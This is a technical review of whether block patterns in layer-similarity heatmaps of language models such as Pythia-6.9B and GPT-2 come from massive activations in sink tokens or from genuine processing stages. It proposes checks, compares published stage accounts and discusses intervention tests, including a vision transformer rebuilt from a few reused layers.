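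Several extreme tokens in one text tend to share a direction, and the unbiased estimator fails when they do. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found that later sink tokens were closely aligned with the first token. Rotating two of them away from it removed both their massive activations and the extra attention, while rotating an ordinary token towards it created both. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a word repeated many times can also act as a sink, so a token's position doesn't reliably indicate whether it is extreme.

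Pooling texts creates the same problem even if each text has only one extreme token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) shows that the first token's vector becomes highly consistent across inputs once its massive activation has formed. A table of residual streams from 100 texts can therefore contain 100 nearly identical extreme vectors. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* stacks the tokens of all its texts, leaving out only padding. It records activations inside the layers, where normalisation limits some of the differences in vector length. Extreme tokens would affect the same procedure more if it were applied to the residual stream.

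Averaging the tokens of each text doesn't solve the problem. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that averaged vectors had a cosine of about 1.000 even for random pairs of words when the first token was included, so it left that token out. Centering would remove the first token's contribution if it were the same in every text, but it shrinks as texts get longer. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compared GPT-2 with a smaller copy using unbiased CKA on averaged vectors from texts of 64 to 256 tokens. If the first token's vector has a norm of 3,000, it adds a vector of norm about 47 to the average of a 64-token text, but only about 12 to that of a 256-token text. Two layers could then look similar partly because both encode how long each text is.

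### Massive activations as the cause of compression

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that an extreme token forces a layer to have a dominant direction. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), they write $M$ for the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ for the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Let $\theta_i$ be the angle between token $i$ and the first token, and

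$$\alpha=\frac1R\sum_{i\neq0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i.$$

The squared length of the whole table along its strongest direction, $\sigma_1^2$, then satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R.$$

The strongest direction gives at least as large a value as any other, so the proof only needs to consider the direction of the first token. Along that direction, the first token contributes $M$ and the others contribute $\alpha R$, so the strongest direction holds at least $(c+\alpha)/(c+1)$ of the total, where $c=M/R$. If the first token is 100 times as long as each of 1,023 others, this share is at least 90.7%, even when the others are all at right angles to it.

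The theorem covers one layer at a time and uses uncentred vectors, so it doesn't apply directly to blocks. But if the same token dominates two layers, their first components have almost the same pattern after centring, with one large value for that token and small, equal values for the rest. Plain CKA between the layers must then be close to 1, whatever direction the extreme vector has in each layer.

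Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the link in six models, including Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B, on 7,500 school maths problems. At each layer they measured the length of the first token's vector and the entropy of the table, which is low when a few directions hold most of its squared length. Entropy fell as the first token's vector grew a thousandfold or more, and the changes in the two had an average correlation of −0.9. In both Pythia models the pattern appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000 and persisted.

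In Pythia-410M, the transition came at layer 5 regardless of the text. Lawson and colleagues found their abrupt change between the autoencoders for layers 4 and 5 of the same model. Both results may come from the same event. If so, the autoencoder result is not independent evidence that the ordinary tokens change.

The team also intervened in Llama 3 8B by stopping the first layer's MLP from adding anything to the first token. That token's vector stayed at most twice as long as the others, entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the sinks disappeared. Pythia-410M builds up its massive activation in more than one layer, so the team had to intervene at layers 0 and 5 to 7 to eliminate the compression. This is strong evidence that massive activations cause the compression in these models. The link to sinks is less general, as the paper notes cases where sinks persisted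 without compression.

### Mix, compress, refine

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that the massive activation of one uninformative token marks real phases of processing, though a sceptic could conclude that the blocks are an artefact of that token. In their account, layers in about the first 20% of the depth mix information widely between tokens. Middle layers then compress the representation and mostly stop mixing, because many attention heads attend to the first token and add almost nothing. From about 85% of the depth, the lengths of the token vectors become more equal and attention makes more specific refinements.

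Their best evidence is the change in attention, which they measured separately from layer similarity. A score for how widely heads spread their attention is above 0.7 in early layers and falls abruptly to 0.3–0.4 when the massive activation appears. Heads in the late layers of Pythia-410M often attend to specific positions, such as the previous token. A boundary produced by one token can therefore coincide with a change in how all tokens exchange information.

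The evidence for three phases is weaker than the evidence for this change in attention. The mixing phase ranges from a single layer in some models to about a fifth of the depth in others, and the first token's vector is very long in almost all layers of Llama 3 8B. Changes in performance don't line up neatly with the proposed boundaries either. When the team read answers to multiple-choice questions from intermediate layers, accuracy in sufficiently large models stayed nearly flat until 40% to 60% of the depth, in the middle of the compression phase, and then rose sharply. They suggest that the MLPs need time to process the compressed signal, but they don't treat the change as another boundary because no massive activation appears or disappears there.

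A different training setup can also remove the compression phase without harming the model, as it removed the pattern in the image networks. Su (2026), in *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors*, trained models of about 450 million parameters with different forms of attention. Gates that control how much each head contributes reduced the average attention to the first token from 26% to 1%, and the middle layers no longer showed a clear dip in the number of directions used. Perplexity improved slightly, from 14.79 to 14.64.

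Su suggests that the gates filter out irrelevant information and so replace the compression phase. If so, the compression phase does serve a function, but that function doesn't require an extreme token. A model that has already learned to use a sink may still depend on it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* found that completely removing the sink always hurt performance, while moderately weakening it helped.

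### Matrices without the sink tokens

No published study appears to have recomputed the layer similarity matrices of GPT-2 or Pythia without sink tokens. This is surprising, because the test needs no retraining and was decisive for the image networks.

The nearest published comparison is *OrthoRank* (2025), which plotted cosine similarity between all layers of Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B for tokens other than the sink. Similarity was high near the diagonal and declined as the layers got further apart. The sink token's similarity stayed close to 1 across all layers after it became a sink. A plot of the sink token alone would therefore show a large block, while the plot for the other tokens looked much more like a smooth band. This makes the concern about GPT-2 and Pythia more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because *OrthoRank* used different models and a different score.

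The heatmap for Pythia-6.9B gives some reason to doubt that the first token fully explains the blocks. If one vector determined the score, all pairs of layers in the middle block would have a CKA close to 1. Brown and colleagues found that similarity fades with distance inside the block, so something else must contribute. Massive activations may still explain the boundaries after layer 3 and before the last layer, because they usually appear near the start of the stack and shrink near the end.

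A July 2026 blog post on GPT-2, *Part 1* of a series on whether tokens form clusters as they pass through transformers, measured CKA between neighbouring layers after scaling every token vector to length 1. It found runs of nearly constant, high similarity with sharp drops between them, so differences in vector length within a layer can't explain all such drops. But the first token stayed in the table, and the post did not compute the full CKA matrix, so it doesn't show whether the runs are blocks.

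### When nearly all tokens become alike

High CKA can also result from collapse, where almost all token vectors become the same. Suppose the first token is at point $q$ and every other token is at point $p$. After centering, the vectors depend only on $q-p$, so the Gram matrix is the same up to scale for any two distinct points. Plain CKA between two such layers is therefore exactly 1, while the unbiased estimator gives 0/0.

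*Part 1* leaves out CKA wherever a layer's effective rank, roughly the number of directions its vectors use, is below 2. It says that CKA between two collapsed layers goes to 1 because their Gram matrices are nearly identical. This is true in the example, but not always. CKA ignores the overall scale of the centred vectors, so if small differences between many tokens remain, it compares those differences, and if only rounding errors remain, the score is meaningless.

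The post's untrained controls show that collapse doesn't require learning. In ALBERT, which applies the same layer repeatedly, almost all pairs of tokens had a cosine similarity above 0.9 by about the third layer when the weights were random. In the trained base model, this took far more repetitions than the usual twelve. In GPT-2 Large, about 75% of pairs were above 0.9 in the untrained model, compared with at most 16% in the trained one.

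An extreme token can make effective rank misleading. The post reports an effective rank of about 1.6 for GPT-2 Small, but it uses vectors at their original lengths, so one very long vector would lower the rank even if the rest were widely spread. Removing extreme tokens and centering the remaining vectors before calculating the rank would be better.

Centering can also produce a false boundary. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) compared the input and output of each layer of RoBERTa using only a special token at the start of each text. This token has the same vector in every text before the first layer, so centering reduced the table of first-layer inputs to zero, and CKA was near zero regardless of what the first layer did.

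### Checks to run

Plotting the length of every token vector at every layer shows whether there are extreme tokens and at which layers they appear and shrink. If those layers are away from the block boundaries, the extreme tokens are unlikely to cause the boundaries. If they are the same layers, the next step is to remove the extreme tokens.

The extreme tokens should stay in the model's input, because deleting the first token would make another token first. They should be removed only from the tables used to compute similarity, and the same tokens must be removed at every layer. It makes sense to rank tokens by the length of their vectors in the middle of the block and remove the top 1%, then more, up to 10% as in the image networks. Removing the same number of random tokens provides a control.

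| Check | If the blocks remain | If the blocks disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the longest tokens | The ordinary tokens have blocks too | A few tokens produced the blocks |
| Remove random tokens instead | The score is stable with fewer tokens | The sample is too small to interpret |
| Scale all tokens to length 1 | Differences in length are not the whole cause | Differences in length produced the blocks |
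| Remove the first principal component | The blocks don't depend on one direction | One direction produced the blocks |

The last two checks can't replace the first. Scaling doesn't change the directions of the activations, and Nguyen and colleagues found that dominant images could still affect CKA after scaling because their directions were similar. Removing the first component can delete variation that all the tokens share. A histogram of the tokens' values on that component helps show whether it reflects dominant tokens or shared variation. A small group far from the rest indicates dominant tokens, while one broad hump indicates shared variation.

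Nearest-neighbour overlap is a useful second score because a few long vectors can directly change only a few neighbour lists. If overlap stays high across a boundary while CKA drops, the ordinary tokens have probably kept their local arrangement. An extreme token may have caused the drop, but *From Plato to Aristotle* shows that CKA can also fall when a layer stretches some distances more than others while keeping their order, which leaves every neighbour list the same. Papers should state exactly which version of CKA they used, since *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) found that different versions give different scores on the same data.

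Agreement between training runs is weaker evidence in language models than in image networks. In image networks, the dominant images differed between runs, but the first token is extreme in many language models, so the same artefact could recur in every run and in unrelated models. A version of GPT-2 without the extreme token would be a better control. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes one, made by removing normalisation from GPT-2 Medium. In that version, the first token's vector stays at a length of about 300 to 500 throughout, whereas in the standard model it is nearly ten times as long as the other tokens' vectors.

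If removing the extreme tokens makes the blocks disappear, but the block boundaries coincide with a change in attention, both the sceptics and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues are partly right. The boundaries would mark the layers where the model starts and stops using a sink, but the similarity inside the block would be weak evidence about the ordinary tokens.

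## Matching the blocks to proposed stages of processing

For blocks that still appear after extreme tokens are removed, the next step is to compare their boundaries with the layers where researchers think the model's processing changes.

In early online discussions, interpretability researchers suggested, based on cosine similarities, that the first few layers of a transformer reshape the geometry of the data on a large scale, later layers make small refinements, and the last layer makes one big jump to the output space. This account fits Pythia-6.9B's blocks of 3, 28 and 1 layers rather well. But it only describes how far each layer moves the residual stream, which the heatmap already shows, so the match is not evidence about function.

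### Detokenization

Detokenization, the joining of word pieces into more useful units, is the usual explanation for the first block. Elhage and colleagues introduced the term in 2022, after finding neurons that respond to "Libertarian", which their model received in two pieces.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, looked for this process in the weights of GPT-2's first layer, without running the model. Up to a constant factor, the score that decides how much attention token $i$ pays to an earlier token $j$ is

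$$s_{ij}=\frac{(e_i+p_i)\,W\,(e_j+p_j)^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}+\frac{b\,(e_j+p_j)^\top}{\sigma_j}.$$

Here $e$ is a token's embedding, $p$ is the embedding of its position, $\sigma$ is the factor that normalisation divides by, and $W$ and $b$ come from the attention head's weights. Multiplying out gives six terms. The term with $e_i$ and $e_j$ measures how strongly a head connects two particular tokens, almost regardless of their positions. For "iens", two heads give the highest value to "sap", which makes "sapiens". For "Jackson", one of them gives high values to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

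Kamoda and colleagues then measured how well this term picks out tokens that belong together, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of the twelve heads scored 0.88, seven others scored above 0.5, and four scored below 0.5. The terms that contain only positions give more weight to nearby tokens. GPT-2 therefore seems to start combining related tokens that are near each other in its first layer.

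Joining word pieces can explain a block only if it also stops where the block ends, and the evidence for that is less favourable. Lad and colleagues found an attention head in Pythia-2.8B that moves information from the earlier pieces of a four-token word to its last piece. They place the head in layer 2, which is the third layer if they count from 0, as their software does, but the first block that Brown and colleagues found in the same model ends after the second layer. Lad and colleagues also suggest that such mechanisms are denser in the first half of a model, which is much longer than two or three layers.

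### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues looked for stages in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models by deleting a layer, so that the residual stream skipped it, or swapping two adjacent layers. They tested every layer and every adjacent pair separately, using a million tokens from the Pile. They compared each altered model with the original by counting how often the top prediction stayed the same and calculating the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

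Models with one layer deleted or two layers swapped kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining, and models with more layers were more robust. This range can only describe layers away from the ends of the stack, because deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic and made the model spread its probability over a great many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. In the middle of the stack, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, which Lad and colleagues take as evidence that the order of some operations doesn't matter.

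They suggest two reasons why GPT-2 is more robust than Pythia. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and so probably encourages redundancy. Its layers also have fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less. Neither reason involves stages, which shows how hard it is to infer stages from a plot of deletion damage. The damage depends on the kind of work a layer does, but also on how much the layer adds and whether other layers can make up for its loss.

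The experiment by itself only distinguishes the layers at the two ends of the stack from those in the middle. The division into four stages is based mainly on other measurements.

### Four stages

| Stage | Proposed work | Main sign |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join nearby tokens into words and names | Attention stays close to the current token |
| Feature engineering | Build up the meaning of each token in context | Probes improve, predictions barely do |
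| Prediction ensembling | Turn meaning into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
| Residual sharpening | Remove what the prediction no longer needs | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber them |

Lad and colleagues found that the share of attention going to the previous five tokens is highest in early layers, which they take as evidence of detokenization. Attention's output also has a larger norm than the MLP's in the first few layers. They count the catastrophic damage from deletion as another sign of detokenization, but this fits poorly with their explanation of the damage. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP has access only to the current token. Lad and colleagues therefore describe the first layer as an extension of the embedding and say that tokens are joined after it. If they are right, deleting the first layer,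 which does the most damage, removes a step that comes before detokenization, and there is a functional break between layers 1 and 2. In Pythia-6.9B, that break lies inside the first block.

Feature engineering is supposed to improve the representation without yet producing a prediction. As evidence of improvement, a probe for the meaning of a word in its context becomes more accurate through the early layers and peaks around the middle. To measure progress towards a prediction, Lad and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and its output matrix $W_U$ to the stream at an intermediate layer:

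$$p_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(x_\ell)\big).$$

If the model stopped at layer $\ell$, its prediction would be $p_\ell$. During feature engineering, the KL divergence between $p_\ell$ and the final prediction falls very little.

Prediction ensembling starts about halfway through the model. Each neuron in an MLP adds a multiple of a fixed vector $w$ to the residual stream, and $W_Uw$ is how much that vector raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens and hardly affects the rest, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers the scores of a few. In eleven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families, prediction neurons first appear around the midpoint, are most common at about 85% of the depth, and then become rarer. Over the same layers, the logit lens's output gets closer to the model's final prediction.

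The word "ensembling" reflects the idea that the model combines signals from many neurons to predict the next token. Lad and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from these neurons' activity whether the next token would be the ending "-ing". Every classifier that used several neurons beat the ones that used a single neuron. This supports the idea, but only for this one ending.

In the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons and the MLPs' outputs are longest. The increase in length appears in all sixteen models that Lad and colleagues measured, including the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models. In some Pythia models, the logit lens becomes less certain in the final layers, so "sharpening" does not always describe what happens there.

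Lad and colleagues allow that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that stages can overlap. They also say that the stages describe averages, and that particular kinds of token probably follow their own paths.

Another problem with the border between the second and third stages is that it depends so much on the logit lens. The lens reads a middle layer as if it stored its prediction in the same directions as the last layer, so it misses a prediction stored in other directions. A tuned lens reduces this problem by learning a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer and applying the logit lens to $A_\ell x_\ell+b_\ell$. Training adjusts them to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

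*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* applied both lenses to eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models and got very different results. In the middle of these models, the logit lens picks the model's final prediction at only 3% to 10% of positions, while the learned lens does so at about 56%. The learned lens also improves continuously from the first layer to the last, with no jump at half depth. The apparent start of prediction in the second half may therefore be partly a change of format.

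The learned lens can also mislead, because it can do well by guessing common tokens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied a tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B and sorted the lens's top predictions by how common the tokens are in Wikipedia. After the first layer, more than 75% of these predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of those early predictions changed by the last layer. A correct prediction from an early layer may therefore reflect the statistics of English rather than anything the model has computed about the text.

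### Three geometric phases

*A Geometric Perspective* uses the learned lens mainly to look for boundaries. At each layer, the paper finds the $k$ directions of the residual stream in which the lens makes its largest corrections. It then averages the cosines of the angles between these directions and those of the next layer. This average rises with depth, stays nearly level and then falls.

To place the boundaries, the paper smooths the curve and cuts it at the middle layer, $m=\lfloor L/2\rfloor$, where $L$ is the number of layers. It draws a straight line from the start of the curve to the middle and another from the middle to the end. In each half, the breakpoint is the layer where the curve is farthest from the line:

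$$b_1=\arg\max_{1\le\ell\le m}D_1(\ell),\qquad b_2=\arg\max_{m\le\ell\le L-1}D_2(\ell),$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the distances to the two lines. The paper repeats this with $k$ at 5%, 10% and 15% of the stream's width and takes the most common answer, or the median if all three differ.

The resulting phases cover on average 20%, 59% and 21% of the depth. According to the paper, the first phase introduces several candidates for the next token, the second raises one above the others, and the third writes that candidate in the form the output matrix can use.

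The method can't confirm or refute a change at half depth. Both lines pass through the curve's middle point, so the distance there is zero and the method never places a breakpoint there. It also returns one breakpoint in each half whatever the curve looks like. For example, the smooth arch $s(t)=4t(1-t)$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1, has no phases. In the first half the line is $2t$, and the gap $2t-4t^2$ is largest at $t=1/4$. By symmetry, the other breakpoint is at $t=3/4$. The method therefore divides the arch into phases of 25%, 50% and 25%, which is not far from the published result. The paper checks that curves with a single peak fit the data well, but the smooth arch would pass that test too.

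How the phases change with depth is better evidence. Across Qwen2.5 models, each additional layer of depth adds about 0.89 layers to the middle phase, 0.11 to the first and none to the last. In OLMo 2 the figures are 0.62, 0.26 and 0.11. If a single arch stretched to fit the model, all three phases would grow in proportion. The three rates have to add up to one, so this is one finding, and a few unusual layers at each end of the stack would be enough to produce it. It agrees with the Pythia heatmaps, in which the first block has three layers in both the 16-layer and 32-layer models.

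The paper acknowledges that its interpretation of the phases rests on correlations, without any interventions. It also includes neither GPT-2 nor Pythia.

### The abstraction phase

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, studied Pythia-6.9B and four other 32-layer models. They took 20-token passages from three collections of text and kept only the last token's vector at each layer. For each layer, they then estimated the intrinsic dimension of the cloud of points these vectors form. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions needed to describe the cloud locally, and it can be far smaller than 4,096, the number of entries in each vector.

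Cheng and colleagues estimated the dimension from distances between neighbouring points. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$, so a point's $2k$-th neighbour is typically about $2^{1/d}$ times as far away as its $k$-th. This ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten. Their estimate is the value of $d$ that best fits the observed ratios.

In Pythia-6.9B and three of the other models, the dimension starts to rise steeply at about layer 6 or 7, and the peak is mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth model, OPT-6.7B, the peak lasts from about layer 17 to layer 23. The exact limits depend on how the peak is defined. Cheng and colleagues end it at the inflection point after the maximum, and start it where the curve reached about the same height on the way up.

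The high-dimensional phase has been tested with better controls than the blocks in the heatmaps. When the models received shuffled text, the dimension stayed low across the layers, and untrained models had no peak. In Pythia, the peak grew during training. The peak therefore depends on learned processing of word order, but nobody has shown that the blocks of Pythia-6.9B do too.

Cheng and colleagues also trained probes on every layer. The length of the sentence and the particular words in it became harder to recover as the dimension rose. Within the peak, probes reached or nearly reached their best accuracy at detecting swapped neighbouring words and words that made no sense in context. So did classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments. Accuracy then stayed roughly level, which suggests that later layers keep this information without developing it further.

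A direct comparison of layers gave a related result. For each passage, Cheng and colleagues found its nearest neighbour at one layer and looked up how that neighbour ranked by distance at another. With $N$ passages and $r_i$ for the rank, the score is

$$\Delta=\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_i,$$

which is close to 0 when neighbours stay neighbours and about 1 when the layers are unrelated. They counted how many of the layers that follow a given layer stay below 0.1. The count dips at the peak, which means that the neighbourhoods there soon stop predicting those further up. This is a similarity measure, and it finds a change in a part of Pythia-6.9B where the CKA heatmap has no boundary.

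Models whose peak starts earlier tend to predict text better. The rank correlation between the start of the peak and the prediction error is 0.65 over fifteen combinations of model and text collection. But these combinations include only five models, and OPT, the one with the late peak, could account for much of the result. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) reports a similar trend within training, with a first phase of "composition" taking up fewer layers as training proceeds. If the first block in a heatmap reflected this phase, its boundary should move to earlier layers in successive Pythia snapshots.

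The peak in dimension is probably compatible with the mix-compress-refine account of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, in which Pythia-6.9B compresses its representation in the middle layers, although the two results seem to conflict. The compression comes from the very large vector of the first token, but Cheng and colleagues measured only the last token.

### Half depth in Pythia-6.9B

Several of these studies include Pythia-6.9B, so their results can be compared directly. Its CKA boundaries lie after layers 3 and 31. Lad and colleagues place the change from building features to making predictions at about half depth, or layer 16. That is inside the long middle block, and it still would be if the estimate were off by ten layers in either direction.

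The evidence for a change at half depth is weaker in Pythia than in the other families. GPT-2 and Phi have more prediction neurons than Pythia, and their logit-lens predictions approach the final prediction more steeply and smoothly. In some Pythia models, the logit-lens predictions approach the final one fastest in the last few layers.

The sharpest change that Lad and colleagues report at half depth is in Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL. They swapped two neighbouring layers and compared the moved layer's output with the normal output of the layer it replaced. In the first half of the model, the MLP outputs were fairly similar, as if neighbouring layers were refining the same thing, but the similarity fell sharply about halfway up. This supports a change in what layers output, though the team did not run the analysis on the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

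Gupta and colleagues provide separate evidence for Pythia-6.9B itself. They had the model answer multiple-choice questions with a letter from A to D and label film reviews "positive" or "negative". Using the tuned lens, they saw the valid options rise to the top of the rankings by the middle layers, and the model's preference then moved between them. They also copied the vector at the answer position from a review prompt into a multiple-choice prompt at the same layer. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in layers beyond a transition.

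Some transition was inevitable, because a vector copied after the last layer completely determines the answer, while one copied near the start contains little information about the task. The transition's location is more informative, because it closely matched the layer at which the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. The copying experiment doesn't use the lens, so this agreement is good evidence that the model determines the type of answer before the specific answer.

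The layers of Pythia-6.9B therefore change function within a run where CKA only falls with the distance between layers. The null model of a residual stream explains how a stage can begin or end without leaving a boundary in the heatmap. Suppose that layers 4 to 16 write features and layers 17 to 31 write predictions. As long as their additions have the same relative length and stay at right angles to the stream, the heatmap is exactly the same as if all 28 layers wrote features.

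The studies also differ in that Brown and colleagues compared tokens within one text, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of thousands of texts. A change in how the model distinguishes texts could be large in the second comparison and barely detectable in the first.

A boundary can also appear where no independently proposed stage matches it. In Pythia-6.9B, the boundary after layer 31 puts the last layer in a block of its own, but residual sharpening covers the last few layers and the third geometric phase covers about a fifth of the stack. Only the informal reading of cosines gives the last layer its own phase, and that phase was inferred from the similarities themselves. The last layer may well be special, since swapping it with its neighbour damages the model. But MLP outputs also have their largest norms near the end, and adding a single large output is enough to produce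 a boundary.

The table converts each account to a 32-layer model. The percentages for the geometric phases are averages over models of different depths, so the conversion is rough.

| Account | Where the work or similarity changes | After which of 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| CKA blocks in Pythia-6.9B, Brown and colleagues | 9% and 97% | 3 and 31 |
| Four stages, Lad and colleagues | First few layers, 50% and about 90% | Early, 16 and 29 |
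| Three geometric phases, *A Geometric Perspective* | 20% and 79% | 6 and 25 |
| Abstraction phase, Cheng and colleagues | About 20% and 63% (later in OPT) | 6 and 20 |
| Collecting options, then choosing, Gupta and colleagues | Usually in the first half | At most 16 |
| Mix, compress, refine, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | About 20% and 85% | 6 and 27 |

Most accounts place a change in the first fifth of the model, but this agreement is loose, since a change at layer 6 is twice as deep as one at layer 3. The accounts differ on almost everything about the upper half.

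With so many proposals, a match is also easy to find. The accounts of stages and phases that give layer numbers place boundaries after layers 6, 16, 20, 25, 27 and 29. A 32-layer model has 31 places where a block could end, and 26 of them are within three layers of at least one of these six. Someone who finds a boundary in a new heatmap will therefore nearly always find a proposed stage to explain it. The match is evidence for the stage only if the account predicted the layer beforehand, or if the boundary and the sign of the stage move together from one model to another.

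### Tokens that take a different path

Gupta and colleagues found that the order of processing depends on the token, whereas all these accounts assume a single order. The tuned lens ranks the model's final choice highly at much earlier layers when that choice is punctuation or a function word, such as "the" or "of", than when it is a noun or a verb. When the answer to a factual question has several tokens, the first needs the most layers, and later ones, such as "York" after "New", appear at earlier layers. So at any given layer, some predictions are much closer to complete than others.

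A more serious objection is that the steps of a computation may not follow the order of the layers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* with questions that require chaining two to four facts. For example, to name the capital of the country where an author was born, a model must first identify the country. If the model takes these steps in layer order, the intermediate answers should appear in lower layers than the final one.

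The test for each answer used Patchscopes, a method that copies a vector into a second prompt and has the model describe what the vector stands for. For questions with two facts, the intermediate answer became readable before the final answer, as expected. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate answer first became readable at layer 4.6 on average, at the last token of the question's subject, and the final answer at layer 10.1, at the last token of the question. But with four facts, the final answer became readable first, at layer 4.2, and the first intermediate answer followed at layer 5.6.

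The reversal is less general than the title suggests. In GPT-J-6B, the other model, the final answer to four-fact questions appeared at layer 9.5 on average, after all three intermediate answers, which appeared at average layers of 5.4, 3.6 and 8.2. The final-answer average comes from only 42 questions. Liu and colleagues report that inversions in individual questions become more common as the number of facts grows.

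An answer that is readable at layer 4 may also have little effect on the model's final output. Liu and colleagues disturbed the activations at different positions and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In Llama 3 8B, where the reversal is clearest, disturbing the last tokens had much less effect than disturbing the subject. They hypothesize that the early answer is like an intuition, which can bias the final choice without being part of the reasoning.

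Defenders of stages can reply that stages describe averages, as Lad and colleagues say. A few unusual questions don't refute a statement about a million tokens of ordinary text. A model could also reverse the order of facts in a chain of reasoning and still build features before it makes predictions.

This reply is fair, but it makes the stages harder to match to blocks. Suppose half of all tokens switch from features to predictions at layer 8 and the other half at layer 24. The average switch is at layer 16, which could suggest a transition at half depth, although no token switches there. A heatmap over all tokens would show two moderate drops in similarity. If the switches were spread over many layers, it would show only a gradual fade, even if every token switched sharply.

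Separate heatmaps for different kinds of token would help tell these cases apart. The model would still process the full text, but the rows used for scoring would be split, with function words in one matrix and nouns in another. If nouns had a boundary at a higher layer than function words, and the tuned lens showed the same delay, the boundary would follow the progress of the computation. If both kinds of token had boundaries after layers 3 and 31, the blocks would more likely reflect something all tokens share, such as the length of the vectors those layers add.

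## Testing by intervention whether the layers of a block do the same work

Matching block boundaries to proposed stages can only show that two things change at about the same depth. To learn whether the layers of a block do the same work, researchers have to alter the model and see what stops working.

A layer that hardly changes the residual stream appears in the middle of a bright square on the heatmap. It may do nothing useful, make a small change that later layers depend on, or repeat its neighbour's operation, as when several consecutive layers each adjust a prediction slightly in the same way. The heatmap looks the same in all three cases, but removing the layer, swapping it with its neighbour or replacing it with a copy of its neighbour should give different results in each.

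| What the layer does | Remove it | Exchange it | Replace it with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | Little harm | Little harm | The neighbour's work happens twice |
| Makes a small but decisive change | Severe harm | Harm if order matters | Severe harm |
| Repeats its neighbour's operation | One repetition fewer | No harm | No harm |

Exchanging two layers can leave the result unchanged even when they do different work. If one layer adds $a$ to the stream $x$ and the next adds $b$, and neither depends on what the other has written, the result is $x+a+b$ in either order, even if $a$ and $b$ have nothing in common. Replacing the second layer with a copy of the first gives $x+2a$, which loses $b$. Copying therefore comes closest to testing whether two layers do the same thing.

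### A vision model rebuilt from a few reused layers

The most direct test so far is on vision transformers. Jacobs and colleagues point out that similar representations can come from quite different computations, and they propose the block-recurrent hypothesis: a few layers, each applied several times in a row, can reproduce the computation of a trained vision transformer. Write $f_\ell(x)$ for the representation of image $x$ after layer $\ell$, and $G_j^{(n)}$ for $n$ applications of the reused layer $G_j$. The hypothesis holds with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if, at every depth $\ell$,

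$$\mathbb E\,\big\lVert f_\ell(x)-\big(G_k^{(n_k)}\circ\dots\circ G_1^{(n_1)}\big)(x)\big\rVert\le\varepsilon,\qquad n_1+\dots+n_k=\ell,$$

with far fewer reused layers than original ones. Because the condition applies at every depth, a substitute that only copies the final output doesn't satisfy it.

The team tested whether the layers of a block do the same work by training a substitute for DINOv2-Base, called Raptor. It has one new layer for each of the model's two max-cut blocks, layers 1–7 and 8–12. The first new layer runs seven times and the second runs five times.

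Each new layer first learned its own block separately, from a mix of DINOv2's correct activations and its own previous output, and the team soon phased out the correct activations. Then they joined the layers and trained the whole chain on its own output. The chain has to learn to handle its own errors because they accumulate. A version with three reused layers, trained only on single steps from correct inputs, scored 3.9% on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs.

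The team judged the result by freezing each model and training a simple output layer on top. The table shows ImageNet accuracy, a score for labelling every pixel (higher is better) and the error in estimating distances in a scene (lower is better).

| Model | ImageNet | Pixel labels | Distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor, 2 reused layers | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Raptor, 3 reused layers | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
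| Raptor, 4 reused layers | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2-Small | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2-Base | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |

Two reused layers keep 96% of the original's ImageNet accuracy, and three keep 98%. But two keep only 83% of the pixel-labelling score, and even four do worse than DINOv2-Small on both of the detailed tasks. The cosine similarity between Raptor's activations and the original's is mostly above 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. The hypothesis doesn't fix $\varepsilon$, so whether this is close enough is a matter of judgement.

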